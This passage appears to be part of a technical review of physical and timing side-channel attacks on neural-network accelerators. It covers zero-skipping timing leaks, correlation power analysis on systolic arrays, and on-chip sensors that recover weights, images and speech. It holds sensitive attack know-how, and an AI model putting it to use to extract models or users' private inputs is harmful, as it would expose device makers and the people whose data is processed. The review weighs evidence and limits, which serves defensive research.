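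Shrivastava and Sarangi reproduced the effect for filters of three, five and seven weights on a one-dimensional input of 32 values, which takes 32 images. They also tested a two-dimensional image of 10 by 10 pixels and a small, five-layer version of LeNet. The effect was clearest in the first layer and weakened in deeper ones, although some information remained. They calculated the number of non-zero values from the convolution itself and left out the noise and fixed block sizes of a real memory bus. They say the attack mainly reveals filter sizes rather than the complete architecture.

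This attack requires the attacker to choose the inputs. A buyer with the device on a bench can usually do that, but someone who only observes a camera in use cannot supply an image with a single bright pixel.

### Zero-skipping and private data

Zero-skipping can also expose the user's data. Researchers have measured such timing leaks on microcontrollers, Intel processors and an Nvidia GPU. None of the three experiments below used an FPGA.

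Maji and colleagues timed individual operations on an 8-bit ATmega328P, a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip, using recordings of the chip's power use to locate each operation. If the software skips a multiplication whenever the input is zero, an observer can tell from these times which pixels are zero. The researchers could then recover recognisable handwritten digits, which are bright strokes on a black background. The method did not work for general images, because few of their pixels are exactly zero.

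Floating-point operations on the ATmega chip leaked more information. The chip has to do them in software, and the time it takes to convert and multiply a number depends on the number's value. Maji and colleagues used these times to recover photographs exactly. The same method was difficult on the other two chips because the RISC-V chip converted every number in the same time and the ARM chip's conversion time hardly varied.

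They also recovered a two-layer digit-recognition network from the time taken by multiplications and ReLU. The recovered weights and biases were exact for networks with integer or one-bit weights, and within 1% for floating-point ones.

Most of this does not apply to an FPGA. Maji and colleagues note that timing a single operation would be very difficult on an accelerator that performs many in parallel. They suggest that carefully chosen inputs and larger lookup tables might still make an attack possible, but they did not test this.

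*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which add a matrix unit that does many multiplications at once to each core of Intel's recent server processors. On a Xeon Gold 5420+, a program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when none of the values were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. In the attack, an ordinary program on the same server sends inputs of its choice to a neural network and times the replies, but does not see the output scores.

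The experiment tried to identify which weights were zero in a single-layer network with 64 weights. If a weight is zero, changing its input from zero to another number does not affect the computation time. The attacker sent many random inputs and checked which positions tended to be non-zero in the ones that took longer to process. The results were 60% correct after five minutes and completely correct after 50 minutes. The attack recovers which weights are zero but not the values of the others, and it does not directly reveal a user's input. Real networks have many layers and far more weights, so their timings would be harder to interpret.

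The cause of the delay is also less certain than the measurements. Dizani and colleagues infer a mechanism like zero-skipping, but they could measure a significant difference only if the matrix unit had been idle beforehand. They suspect that the unit has its own clock, which steps up through lower frequencies to full speed, and they found that the length of this adjustment also depends on the data. An FPGA accelerator with a fixed clock would not have this adjustment. On a busy server, the matrix unit would seldom be idle long enough for the leak to appear.

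In *FEATUREBLEED*, much of the same team (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) then looked for private data in response times. They considered services that add hidden information to a request before running the network. A hospital service, for example, might receive a patient's identifier, retrieve the medical record and return only a decision. The observer, a customer, sees that decision and the response time. The observer first collects response times for similar records whose hidden values are known to them, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier then predicts the hidden value for a new request from the response time, the decision and whatever the customer already knows about the person.

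The experiments ran on real hardware, using Intel's AVX and AMX instructions and an Nvidia A100 GPU. The table shows how often the classifier correctly predicted five attributes in a set of Texas hospital records.

| Hidden attribute | Intel AVX | Intel AMX | Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical procedure (10 types) | 61.0% | 61.1% | 70.3% |
| Sex | 58.2% | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Ethnicity | 74.6% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
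| Race | 23.2% | 20.9% | 43.6% |
| Source of admission | 41.4% | 43.8% | 50.9% |

The average for surgical procedures covers a wide range. The classifier recognised 99% of caesarean sections but only 24% of operations on blood vessels. In other data sets, it identified marital status 45% of the time, compared with 20% for random guesses among the five possibilities. It identified the organ in a medical scan 25% of the time, compared with 9% for random guesses among 11.

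These figures probably overstate what timing alone reveals. The classifier also uses the decision and the known facts about the person, and a caesarean section is easy to guess for some patients without timing data. Asher and colleagues measure the improvement over a uniform random guess, which is a weak baseline if one answer is much more common than the others. Their direct measurements are stronger evidence of a timing leak. On AMX, average times for some pairs of organs, such as the left and right kidney, differed by up to 30,000 processor cycles, or about ten microseconds at 3 GHz. The proportion of zeros inside the network also differed between patients with different procedures, and more zeros meant shorter times.

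The classifier's accuracy generally rose with the size of the network, from 50.1% with 336 parameters to 99.4% with about a million, although a network with about 265,000 parameters leaked slightly less than one with 67,000. Adding layers improved the prediction up to a depth of five and then made it somewhat worse.

Asher and colleagues estimate that switching off zero-skipping would double the run time and raise the energy of an AMX operation by up to 25%, but they did not measure the chip with the feature switched off. The 25% comes from the energy of an operation, which was 12 nanojoules when all its operands were zero and 15 nanojoules when they were not. Some of this difference would probably exist without skipping, because zeros cause fewer bits to flip. The 25% is therefore best read as an upper limit for operations on zeros, and the increase would be much smaller for a network with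 few zeros.

The accuracies and the energy estimate do not transfer to an FPGA, which has different arithmetic units, clock and memory. The link between zeros and run time applies to any accelerator that skips zeros, but how clearly it shows depends on the design. For example, if a group of parallel units has to wait for the slowest one, the run time depends on the unit with the fewest zeros, not on the total number of zeros.

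An FPGA designer, unlike a customer of Intel or Nvidia, can also decide whether the circuit skips zeros. The slowdown from not skipping them is simple to estimate for a given layer. If ideal zero-skipping would remove 40% of the multiplications, performing them all takes 67% longer.

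## Laboratory measurements of power and radiation

A constant-time accelerator still draws power that depends on its data. Its fixed schedule makes power measurements easier to analyze because the same multiplication happens at the same point in every trace, so an observer can align thousands of traces and compare them at that point.

Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, distinguish two ways of analyzing power traces. Simple power analysis inspects one or a few traces directly for coarse features, such as the boundary between two layers. Differential power analysis applies statistics to many traces and can find effects too small to see in any one of them. Correlation power analysis (CPA), a form of differential analysis, is the usual method for recovering weights and works the same way on electromagnetic radiation.

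### Correlation power analysis

CPA tests every possible value of a weight. For each one, the attacker predicts the power for a series of known inputs from the Hamming weight or Hamming distance, and compares the predictions with the measurements using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

ρ(w) = Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √( Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)² · Σ (hᵢ − h̄)² )

Here *Pᵢ* is the measured power for input *i*, *hᵢ* is the prediction for that input if the weight is *w*, and the bars denote averages. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. Constant background power and the choice of units do not affect it, so the attacker does not need to know how much energy a bit flip takes. The attacker chooses the guess with the largest absolute correlation.

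Suppose a register starts at zero and receives the product of a known input and a secret weight of 3. The table gives invented power readings for four inputs, and the number of ones in the binary product for three guesses of the weight.

| Input | Measured power | Weight 3 | Weight 5 | Weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 13 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 21 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
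| Correlation | | 0.97 | −0.09 | 0.97 |

For a weight of 3, the predictions differ from their average by 0, −2, 0 and 2, and the measurements differ from theirs by 0, −3, −1 and 4. The correlation is therefore 14 / √(8 × 26), or about 0.97. A weight of 5 clearly does not fit, but a weight of 6 fits exactly as well as 3.

### Why a weight and its double look alike

Doubling a binary number shifts every bit one place to the left and adds a zero at the end, so the number of ones stays the same unless a one is shifted out of the register. With an input of 5, the weights 3 and 6 give the products 15 (1111) and 30 (11110), which both contain four ones.

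Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis*, give the example of the weights 11, 22, 44 and 88, which are indistinguishable for non-negative inputs. Negative inputs separate them only slightly, so a little measurement noise can make the wrong weight rank first. Ciphers such as AES do not have this problem, because they contain a non-linear step that makes the power predictions for different keys unrelated.

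The next multiplication can distinguish the candidates, because the circuit adds its product to the first product. Suppose the second weight is 65 and its input is 1. If the first weight is 3, the register changes from 15 to 80 and six bits flip. If the first weight is 6, the register changes from 30 to 95 and two bits flip.

The attacker does not know the second weight either, and doubling both weights would shift every sum by one bit and look the same. In this example, the weights are 3 and 65, which cannot both be doubled because a signed eight-bit number cannot represent 130. They also cannot be halved, because both are odd. The ambiguity therefore remains only if every weight in the sum can be doubled or halved at once.

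### Weights from systolic arrays

Early attacks targeted microcontrollers, which perform one multiplication at a time. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) describes recovering weights from the radiation of an 8-bit ATmega328P chip whose package the researchers had opened. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight on an ARM Cortex-M4, with a 99% success rate from 171 traces. They had first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board, and they attacked only the first weight of the network.

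Yoshida and colleagues tested whether CPA also works on a systolic array, where several units compute at once. They assumed that the manufacturer encrypts the weights in external memory, so probing the memory bus would not reveal them. The chip must still decrypt the weights before multiplying by them, and the attack targets the registers that hold the running sums.

One experiment used two arrays of 3 by 3 units on a Xilinx Spartan-3A FPGA, on a board designed for side-channel research. Both arrays used eight-bit inputs and weights. In the first, a wavefront array, each unit keeps its own running sum while inputs and weights move from unit to unit. In the second, as in Google's TPU, the weights stay in place while the sums move. The attacker knows the accelerator's design and the network's architecture and can supply any input, but does not need to see the output.

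With 20,000 traces, ordinary CPA recovered the correct weights at seven of the nine units in the wavefront array. At the other two, it confused weights that were expected to look alike, returning 11, 23 and 36 at one unit instead of 22, 46 and 73.

Yoshida and colleagues kept the few best guesses for the first weight, followed each one through the later sums, and chose the combination that fitted best at the end. Keeping four guesses requires 2,304 correlations for three weights, while testing every possible combination requires almost 17 million. The method recovered all nine weights from the wavefront array. With 50,000 traces from the TPU-style array, it recovered six weights and narrowed the other three to either the correct values (−92, −20 and −104) or one incorrect set (−23, −5 and −26).

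Each weight in the incorrect set is exactly a quarter of the correct one. All three correct weights happen to be divisible by four, so dividing them leaves almost the same pattern of bit flips. The other two columns each contain an odd weight. Real layers usually add up dozens or hundreds of products, and the weights in such a sum would rarely all be even.

In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) attacked arrays that kept eight-bit weights in place on a SAKURA-G board. On a single column of three units, correlation power analysis (CPA) could not identify the first weight directly, even with 100,000 traces, because the correct value ranked only about fiftieth. They kept the top 50 guesses and used the later sums to choose between them. With this method, 20,000 traces were enough to recover all three weights.

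The same method largely failed on an array of 3 by 3 units. After 460,000 traces, it had recovered only the three weights in the column farthest from the inputs. Li and colleagues then repeated the attack on noise-free simulated traces, and it again failed on the other two columns. It failed because the columns interfered with each other. An input moves across the array from one column to the next, so two units can hold sums that depend on the same input at the same time, and their power consumption rises and falls together. When only one column had non-zero weights, CPA recovered that column from at most 30,000 traces.

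An attacker with a second, identical device can remove the interference. Li and colleagues loaded the three weights they had recovered into such a device, set its other weights to zero, and recorded its power for the same inputs. Subtracting these traces from the originals removed that column's contribution and exposed the next column's. Repeating this recovered all nine weights from 40,000 traces of the target, plus the traces recorded for subtraction. This method needed fewer than a tenth as many target traces as the earlier 460,000, so that figure reflected the limits of one method.

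### Does parallelism protect the weights?

Designers sometimes hope that an accelerator with many multipliers is safe because the other units obscure the signal from the one an attacker wants to measure. How well this works depends on whether the units receive the same input or different ones.

If *n* similar units work on unrelated inputs, their contributions to the power are independent. The total then varies *n* times as much as the contribution of one unit, and the best possible correlation with that unit is

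ρ = 1 / √n

With 64 units, the correlation ρ is at most 0.125. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with 1/ρ², so 64 units require about 64 times as many traces as one. This slows the attack, but an attacker who can keep measuring will eventually succeed.

In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) showed that units that share an input behave differently. They studied a row of units that each compute one neuron of the same layer. All the units receive the same input in each clock cycle but multiply it by different weights. An attacker measures the power of the whole chip and tries to recover the weights of one unit.

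When Brosch and colleagues added units in simulations without noise, the correlation for the correct guess fell quickly, then levelled off after about 30 units. For the eighth multiplication, it settled at about 0.39, compared with 0.18 for 30 independent units. Because all the units respond to the same input, the correct guess fits better than it would with independent inputs, but the wrong guesses improve even more. A wrong weight can match the units' combined activity more closely than the correct weight of any single unit does. With about 15 units, a wrong guess had the highest correlation. Averaging more traces would not help, because there was no noise to remove.

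Brosch and colleagues then built the circuit on a Xilinx Artix-7 FPGA, with eight-bit inputs and weights. Loading the next input obscured the first product, so they guessed the first two weights together, testing 65,536 combinations. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to identify both weights, though the correct pair's correlation of about 0.79 was only slightly higher than the best wrong pair's, at about 0.77. With eight or more units, the attack recovered no weights from 100,000 traces. Weights from a trained network gave similar results to random ones.

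This is good evidence that ordinary CPA on whole-chip power fails when about eight or more units share an input and store their sums in registers, but it does not establish a general threshold for safety. Brosch and colleagues did not try Li and colleagues' method of subtracting the power of units whose weights are already known. That method needs one column that is easy to attack first, and a row of identical units may not have one.

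An attacker can also measure radiation locally with a small antenna close to the chip. The antenna picks up nearby circuits more strongly than distant ones, so the attacker may have to deal with only a few units at a time. Brosch and colleagues estimate that the antenna would have to isolate four or fewer units on their FPGA, but they did not test this.

An attacker can also reduce the interference by choosing the inputs. Brosch and colleagues cite an attack that recovered filter weights from a highly parallel accelerator, but only when every input except one was zero.

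Results from GPUs suggest that even very high parallelism does not guarantee protection. Mohammadi and colleagues recovered convolutional weights from the radiation of Nvidia GPUs in an attack called BarraCUDA. *Kraken* (2026) extends weight recovery to Tensor Cores, the matrix units of newer GPUs, where greater parallelism produces more noise. It uses higher-order attacks, which examine variances or combinations of points in a trace as well as the average at each point. GPUs differ too much from FPGAs for these results to predict how many traces an attack on an FPGA would need, but an FPGA design that resists attacks on averages may still be vulnerable to higher-order ones.

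A dataflow accelerator runs all its layers at once, so neurons in one layer may share an input while other layers work on different data. Brosch and colleagues leave this combination to future work.

### Recovering the input image

An attacker can recover a network's input without isolating the power consumption of a single multiplier. In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) recovered images from the combined power consumption of a whole convolution unit. Their target network recognised handwritten digits using one-bit weights and ran on a SAKURA-G board with a Spartan-6 FPGA. The attacker knew the size of the images and the structure of the first layer, but not its weights.

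The circuit slides a filter across the image by one pixel per clock cycle. Over a plain background, the pixels under the filter hardly change between cycles, so fewer bits flip and the circuit uses less power than when the filter is over a pen stroke. Marking every low-power cycle as background produces a silhouette of the digit from a single trace. A design tool estimated that the convolution unit used more than 80% of the circuit's power, which explains why this simple method works.

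Wei and colleagues tested the silhouettes on a separate network that classified 99.2% of the original digits correctly. It correctly classified 81.6% of the silhouettes from a 3 by 3 filter and 64.6% of those from a 5 by 5 filter. The larger filter blurs the outline because a cycle counts as background only if all the pixels under the filter match.

An attacker who can first run known images on the device gets more detail. Wei and colleagues recorded the power for 300 images with nine different filters, and stored the pixel values for each combination of power readings. The power in any cycle of the 3 by 3 circuit depends on 12 pixels: the nine under the filter and the three it has just left. Each new measurement therefore gave many possible sets of pixels, but neighbouring filter positions overlap and must agree on the pixels they share. On 200 other images, this method raised recognition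 to 89.8% for the 3 by 3 filter and 79% for the 5 by 5 filter. Averaging the candidates for each pixel without checking for agreement reduced recognition to 15% and 10% respectively.

Digits on a black background are easy to recover, and the profiling images came from the same dataset as the test images. Wei and colleagues also recovered one mammogram, in which the outline of the breast and the gradual change in brightness remained visible. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) extends input recovery to ImageNet photographs, but with sensors on the chip itself.

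Parallelism may offer little protection against the silhouette method. The circuit applied its 64 filters one after another. If it applied them all at once to the same pixels, every filter would draw little power over a plain background, and the contrast with a pen stroke might even increase. Wei and colleagues did not test such a design.

The table compares the experiments on FPGAs.

| Study | FPGA | Circuit | Traces | Result |
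|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Spartan-6 | Convolution unit, one-bit weights | One per image, or nine with profiling | 81.6% of digits recognisable, or 89.8% with profiling |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Spartan-3A | 3 by 3 wavefront array, eight-bit | 20,000 | All nine weights |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Spartan-3A | 3 by 3 TPU-style array, eight-bit | 50,000 | Six weights, two options for the other three |
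| Li and colleagues | SAKURA-G board | Column of three units, eight-bit | 20,000 | All three weights |
| Li and colleagues | SAKURA-G board | 3 by 3 array, eight-bit | 40,000, plus profiling | All nine weights |
| Brosch and colleagues | Artix-7 | One unit, eight-bit | About 20,000 | Both targeted weights |
| Brosch and colleagues | Artix-7 | Eight or more units sharing an input, eight-bit | 100,000 | No weights |

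### From the test bench to a product

The researchers prepared their circuits and boards to make measurement easy. Li and colleagues added a signal that marks the start of each computation, so they could always locate it in a trace. An attacker measuring a product has to find that point from the trace itself, and any misalignment between traces weakens the correlation.

The clocks were also slow, at 1.5 MHz for Li and colleagues' FPGA and 1 MHz for Brosch and colleagues' Artix-7. At higher speeds, capacitors on the supply line blend the power of one clock cycle into the next. An accelerator running at 200 MHz would complete 200 cycles in the time the Artix-7 took to complete one.

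The attackers in these experiments also start out knowing a lot about their target. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed physical attacks on neural networks and found that every method for recovering weights either assumes that the attacker knows the architecture or has to extract it first. The attacks they reviewed also assume a device without countermeasures. Assuming a known architecture can be realistic, since many products use published ones. Attackers can also recover an architecture from radiation, as in an earlier attack on a one-bit network on an FPGA that Brosch and colleagues describe. That attack then estimated the weights by querying the network, which required its full output scores, and the copy's accuracy differed from the original's.

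Most of the literature also concerns simpler hardware than commercial accelerators. A separate review, Potluri and Koushanfar's *SoK*, reports that 64% of published work on stealing neural networks through hardware, including work on defences, deals with devices that compute serially, whereas most current products compute in parallel.

Network size is a further obstacle. The largest arrays in the weight-recovery experiments held nine weights, while the second layer of AlexNet alone has 614,400. Li and colleagues expect the work their attack requires to grow in proportion to the number of weights, which would be manageable if every guess were correct. But CPA requires the inputs of each multiplication, and beyond the first layer, the attacker has to calculate them from the weights already recovered, so a mistake in one layer makes the predictions for the next less accurate. Horváth and colleagues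 simulated this effect and concluded that current methods are inefficient for deep networks.

Recovered weights are also difficult to check. An attacker could load them into a second device and compare its outputs with the target's, but matching outputs for some inputs do not prove that every weight is correct. Yoshida and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed individual weights this way.

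## Power measured from inside the FPGA

The laboratory attacks all need someone at the board with a probe or an antenna. A circuit on the same FPGA can measure power instead, because all circuits on the chip share one supply network and a lower supply voltage slows their signals.

### How one circuit senses another

When an accelerator draws a current *I*, the voltage that reaches its neighbours drops. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AmpereBleed*, give the size of the drop as

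V_drop = I · R + L · ΔI / Δt

Here *R* is the resistance of the supply network and *L* is its inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current. A burst of multiplications increases the current abruptly, so both terms grow. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so signals in the neighbouring circuit take slightly longer to arrive.

A time-to-digital converter (TDC) measures this extra delay. It sends a signal down a chain of delay elements and records how many elements the signal has passed after a fixed time. If each element takes 20 picoseconds and the sensor records the position after two nanoseconds, the signal has passed 100 elements. If a voltage drop makes each element 2% slower, the signal passes only 98. The sensor repeats this at every clock tick, and the series of counts is a power trace. The attacker downloads the trace over the normal connection to their own part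 of the chip.

Researchers also use ring oscillators and routing delay sensors. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic in which a signal circulates more slowly when the voltage falls. Each reading requires counting many rounds, so a ring oscillator samples less often than a time-to-digital converter (TDC). A routing delay sensor compares the arrival times of one signal over many ordinary wires. Meyers reports that this type picks up more of the victim's signal than a TDC does.

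All these sensors respond to all activity on the chip, so the attacker still has to isolate the victim's and find when an inference begins. Meyers observed a voltage drop at that moment, which could serve as a trigger, but the experiments used a signal from the accelerator instead.

### Folding and number formats

Folding reuses one physical unit for several neurons, so an attacker who ignores folding can misjudge a layer's size from its power trace. A layer of 64 neurons folded onto 16 units has 16 units active in each cycle, the same as an unfolded layer of 16 neurons, although the folded layer repeats its pattern four times.

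In 2022, Meyers, Gnad and Tahoori used FINN to build 26 combinations of network and folding, and recorded traces from them with TDCs on two PYNQ-Z1 boards. One board supplied the traces for training a classifier, and the other was the victim. A classifier trained only on unfolded layers recognised the width of every unfolded layer, but on the second board it was right for only 44% of folded ones. Adding folded layers to the training data raised this to 79%.

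The researchers then split the attack into two steps. A classifier first determined the folding from the rhythm of the trace and was right 98% to 100% of the time on the second board. Another classifier, trained only on layers with that folding, then determined the width, and it was always right in the example they give, which used fourfold folding. The folding classifier remained at least 93% accurate when it was trained on traces from an ordinary office and the victim ran at 0, 40 or 70 °C.

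For the fully connected networks, these classifiers chose among only four widths (16, 20, 32 or 64 neurons per hidden layer), and the attacker already knew the number of layers. A network in a product could have any width, but a classifier can only identify widths that were in its training data.

Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, recovered the folding and the number format together. They built eight FINN versions of one small digit recogniser, with four degrees of folding and either four-bit or six-bit numbers, and recorded 800 traces of each on a PYNQ-Z2 board. The number format matters for extracting the weights because correlation power analysis has to predict the bits in a register.

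Their measurements were less controlled than those of Meyers and co-authors. The attacker started recording in the middle of a batch, when every layer was already processing a different image, and the processor on the same chip was running Linux. The attacker also could not repeat an input to average out the noise. Each trace lasted as long as the slowest layer took, about 1.3 milliseconds or 129,000 samples. Principal component analysis reduced each trace to at most a few dozen numbers, and a simple classifier compared these with the stored examples.

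| Classifier | Traces | Average accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 91.84% | 337 ms |
| Random forest | 1 | 96.70% | 421 ms |
| Random forest | 4 | 99.96% | 790 ms |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of over 95% in 337 milliseconds, but the two figures come from different classifiers. The times were measured on a large server and exclude recording and transferring the trace. They still show that computation is no obstacle, since the feature extraction that Meyers and co-authors had used took about 110 seconds per trace on the same server.

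The attacker in this experiment already knew the network and the eight possible versions of the accelerator. Lomet and colleagues describe only one board, so accuracy could be lower on a second chip. The result is best seen as a first step that provides the hardware details needed for a later attack on the weights or inputs.

### Weights

In 2022, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues recovered weights with an on-chip sensor for the first time (*High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*). They attacked part of a network with one-bit weights on a Kintex-7 FPGA. In each clock cycle, the circuit added one pixel to a running sum or subtracted it, depending on the weight. The attacker knew the pixels and predicted how many bits of the sum would flip.

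Three one-bit weights have only eight possible combinations, so the attacker could test them all. The correct combination stood out after 25,000 traces from the on-chip TDC, compared with 400 from an oscilloscope on the same board. This 62.5-fold difference is a useful estimate of how many more traces an attacker needs without physical access to the board.

The experimental setup also made the attack considerably easier. One multiply-and-add unit produced too weak a signal, so Dubey and colleagues placed 256 copies of it on the chip, all doing the same calculation. They expect the attack to work with fewer copies if the attacker collects more traces. A single unit would produce 1/256 of the signal. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, so if the noise stayed the same, the attack would need about 1.6 billion traces.

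A real accelerator has hundreds of units, but they hold different weights, so their signals interfere instead of adding up. Brosch and colleagues found that eight units on an Artix-7 were enough to defeat the attack with external measurements. Dubey and colleagues show that a time-to-digital converter (TDC) can pick up the influence of a weight, but their experiment covered only the first three weights, so it gives little evidence of how an attacker would extract a whole network.

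### Images and speech

Attacks that recover inputs have advanced much further. In an early example from 2021, Moini and colleagues used time-to-digital converters (TDCs) to recover handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels from a network with one-bit weights. They averaged many traces and removed noise to make the digits recognisable. Two conditions made the attack easier. The victim ran at only 1 to 5 MHz, and one-bit weights produce an unusually distinct power signal.

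Power2Picture, a 2023 attack by Huegle, Meyers and colleagues, uses a generative neural network to reconstruct input images from power traces. To train the network, the attacker runs known images on their own board and records the traces. The training error includes differences in brightness and in how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. The attacker then feeds the trained network a trace from the victim's board. The victim was a FINN accelerator with four-bit activations, running at 50 MHz.

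Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori extended the method to speech in 2026. Their victim recognised 35 spoken words from spectrograms of one-second recordings. A spectrogram is an image that shows which frequencies are present at each moment. Each one had 80 by 81 values, about eight times as many as a digit image. The attacker used routing delay sensors and added a diffusion model, a network that refines a rough image in many small steps.

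Both studies measured success by giving the recovered inputs to a classifier and counting how many it recognised. For images, the table shows the results from the better of two training variants, and for speech, it shows the results from single traces.

| Input | Victim's board | Originals recognised | Recovered inputs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| Digits | PYNQ-Z1, 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.6% |
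| Digits, victim with different weights | PYNQ-Z1 | 98.9% | 92.9% |
| Clothing | PYNQ-Z1 | 88.0% | 65.0% |
| Digits | ZCU104 | 98.9% | 55.1% |
| Digits, attacker trained on the victim's own board | ZCU104 | 98.9% | 73.0% |
| Spoken words | PYNQ-Z2 | 92.2% | 81.0% |
| Spoken words | ZCU104 | 92.2% | 62.7% |

The digit results on the PYNQ-Z1 are strong evidence because the attacker trained on a different board and the researchers recompiled the victim's design, which changed its layout on the chip. The attack also worked when the victim had trained its own weights. It was much less reliable on the ZCU104, which has about six times as many logic cells. Meyers attributes this to smaller voltage swings on that board. Cloud FPGAs are larger still, so results from small boards probably overstate the risk to them.

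A generative network trained only on digits will always produce something like a digit. The recognition rate is therefore good evidence that the trace identifies which digit the victim processed, but weaker evidence that every stroke is in the right place. The speech study tested this concern more directly by leaving five words out of the training data and repeating the experiment with a different five each time. Average recognition over all 35 words was 74.4%. If the other 30 words stayed at about 81%, the network recovered roughly a third of the unseen words, far more than the 2.9% expected from guessing, so it had learned something about sound in general as well as the words in its training data.

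The attack was much weaker when the victim processed the raw sound wave instead of a spectrogram. The best recognition rate for the recovered audio was 35.8%, compared with 86.1% for the original audio. The recovered audio matched the original's loudness over time but not its frequencies.

An attacker may be more interested in the class a network predicts than in its input. The predicted class normally has little effect on power consumption, but an attacker who supplies the trained network can increase that effect. Meyers and co-authors added terms to the training process that made power patterns similar within a class and different between classes. This improved recovery of the predicted class by up to 33% without changing the hardware. A defender can use the same idea to train a network that leaks less.

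### Photographs with invented colour

In 2026, Etim, Erol and Szefer published colour reconstructions of photographs at 224 by 224 pixels in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*. Part of each picture comes from the sensor and part from software, and the researchers measure the difference between the two.

The victim was one of the 64 filters in the first layer of the image classifier VGG-19. It ran alone on a PYNQ-Z2 board, apart from the attacker's TDC. The researchers slowed it to 25 MHz and modified it to draw more power. The sensor could store readings for only half an image at a time, so the victim had to process the same image at least twice. Transferring the data for one colour image took about 33 minutes, although a faster connection would remove most of that delay.

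If the accelerator processes red, green and blue at the same time, the trace contains only a grey image. A colouring program then adds plausible colours. Etim and colleagues measured the structural similarity between these pictures and the originals, where 1 means identical. The grey and coloured versions both averaged 0.417 over five photographs, so adding colour did not make the pictures more accurate.

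The sensor measures real colour only if the accelerator processes the three channels one after another. These reconstructions looked sharper and closer to the originals, but their average similarity was still only about 0.43. Some of the shortfall comes from enlarging a small image to the size of the original photograph, which alone limits the score to 0.781. On simple test patterns, the sensor reproduced large black and white areas well but turned smooth gradients into bands of grey.

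Etim and colleagues consider a different attack with a better physical basis, because power follows a pixel's Hamming weight, the number of ones in its binary value, more closely than its brightness. The values 127 and 128 look almost the same in a picture, but 127 has seven ones in binary and 128 has only one. They converted a large set of photographs into maps of Hamming weights and trained classifiers on them. The best classifier recognised 74.2% of 50,000 such maps, but software had calculated the maps directly from the photographs, without the errors that a power measurement would introduce.

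The researchers tested only nine photographs using maps from the real sensor. The best classifier recognised four, and no classifier recognised any of the three low-contrast photographs. The four out of nine is the evidence for what this sensor could recover, while the 74.2% shows how much these counts reveal about a photograph.

Clock speed remains an obstacle for all the attacks on inputs. According to Etim and colleagues, accelerators in cloud FPGAs usually run at 100 to 300 MHz, while the victims in these attacks ran at 50 MHz or less. The sensor gets fewer samples per operation when the victim runs faster. The folding experiments ran at a more realistic 100 MHz, but their target is a pattern that repeats many times rather than the value of a single pixel.

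### Reading the board's own sensors

An attacker may be able to measure the FPGA's power use without placing a circuit on it. Many boards combine an FPGA with ordinary processor cores and have sensors that monitor the current to each part. Zhang and colleagues found that on AMD's ZCU102 board, any program on the processor could read these sensors through a standard Linux interface, without administrator rights. An attacker could therefore get the readings through a malicious update or an infected program.

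Current is more useful here than voltage because the board's regulators hold the FPGA's supply voltage within a narrow range, while the current rises with activity. To compare the two signals, Zhang and colleagues switched on up to 160,000 small power-consuming circuits in 160 steps. Each step changed the current reading by about 40 of its smallest increments, while the voltage reading barely changed. The current reading varied 261 times as much as a ring oscillator's.

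A classifier trained on the current patterns of 39 image-recognition networks could identify which one was running on AMD's DPU, a commercial shared engine with encrypted design files. It was right 99.7% of the time from three seconds of readings and 98.0% of the time from one second, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Five seconds of readings from the memory chips' current alone gave 95.8% accuracy.

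The sensor updates only every 35 milliseconds, during which a circuit at 300 MHz completes 10.5 million clock cycles. The attack therefore compares average consumption over many inferences and cannot isolate a single multiplication. It can recognise a network that the attacker has already recorded, which is useful if the victim runs a published model, but it did not reconstruct an unknown architecture, weights or images. It also requires a board with such sensors and an operating system that lets ordinary users read them. Restricting the readings to administrators would block this attack, but ordinary monitoring programs would also lose access.

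### One customer per chip

All the attacks with TDCs or similar circuits assume that the attacker can place a circuit next to the victim's. The large cloud providers do not currently allow this. Etim and colleagues report that Amazon gives each FPGA to one customer at a time, both in its older F1 service and in F2, which has been generally available since December 2024. Zhang and colleagues describe sharing an FPGA between customers as a research topic that has not reached commercial practice.

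Researchers give reasons for studying shared FPGAs anyway. A single customer often leaves much of a large chip unused, so a provider could earn more by dividing it. Academic groups have already built systems that do this, and according to Etim and colleagues, providers are exploring the idea. It is also better to learn about the leak before such a service opens than after customers depend on it. These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't make the attack a present danger in the cloud.

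A hidden sensor could also end up on a chip that has only one user. Companies often build FPGA designs from different suppliers' ready-made blocks, any of which could contain a sensor. Meyers lists a single device with hidden sensors as a possible attack setting. This seems a more immediate concern than cloud sharing for makers of cameras, vehicles and medical devices, although the experiments did not test a commercial product with such a block.

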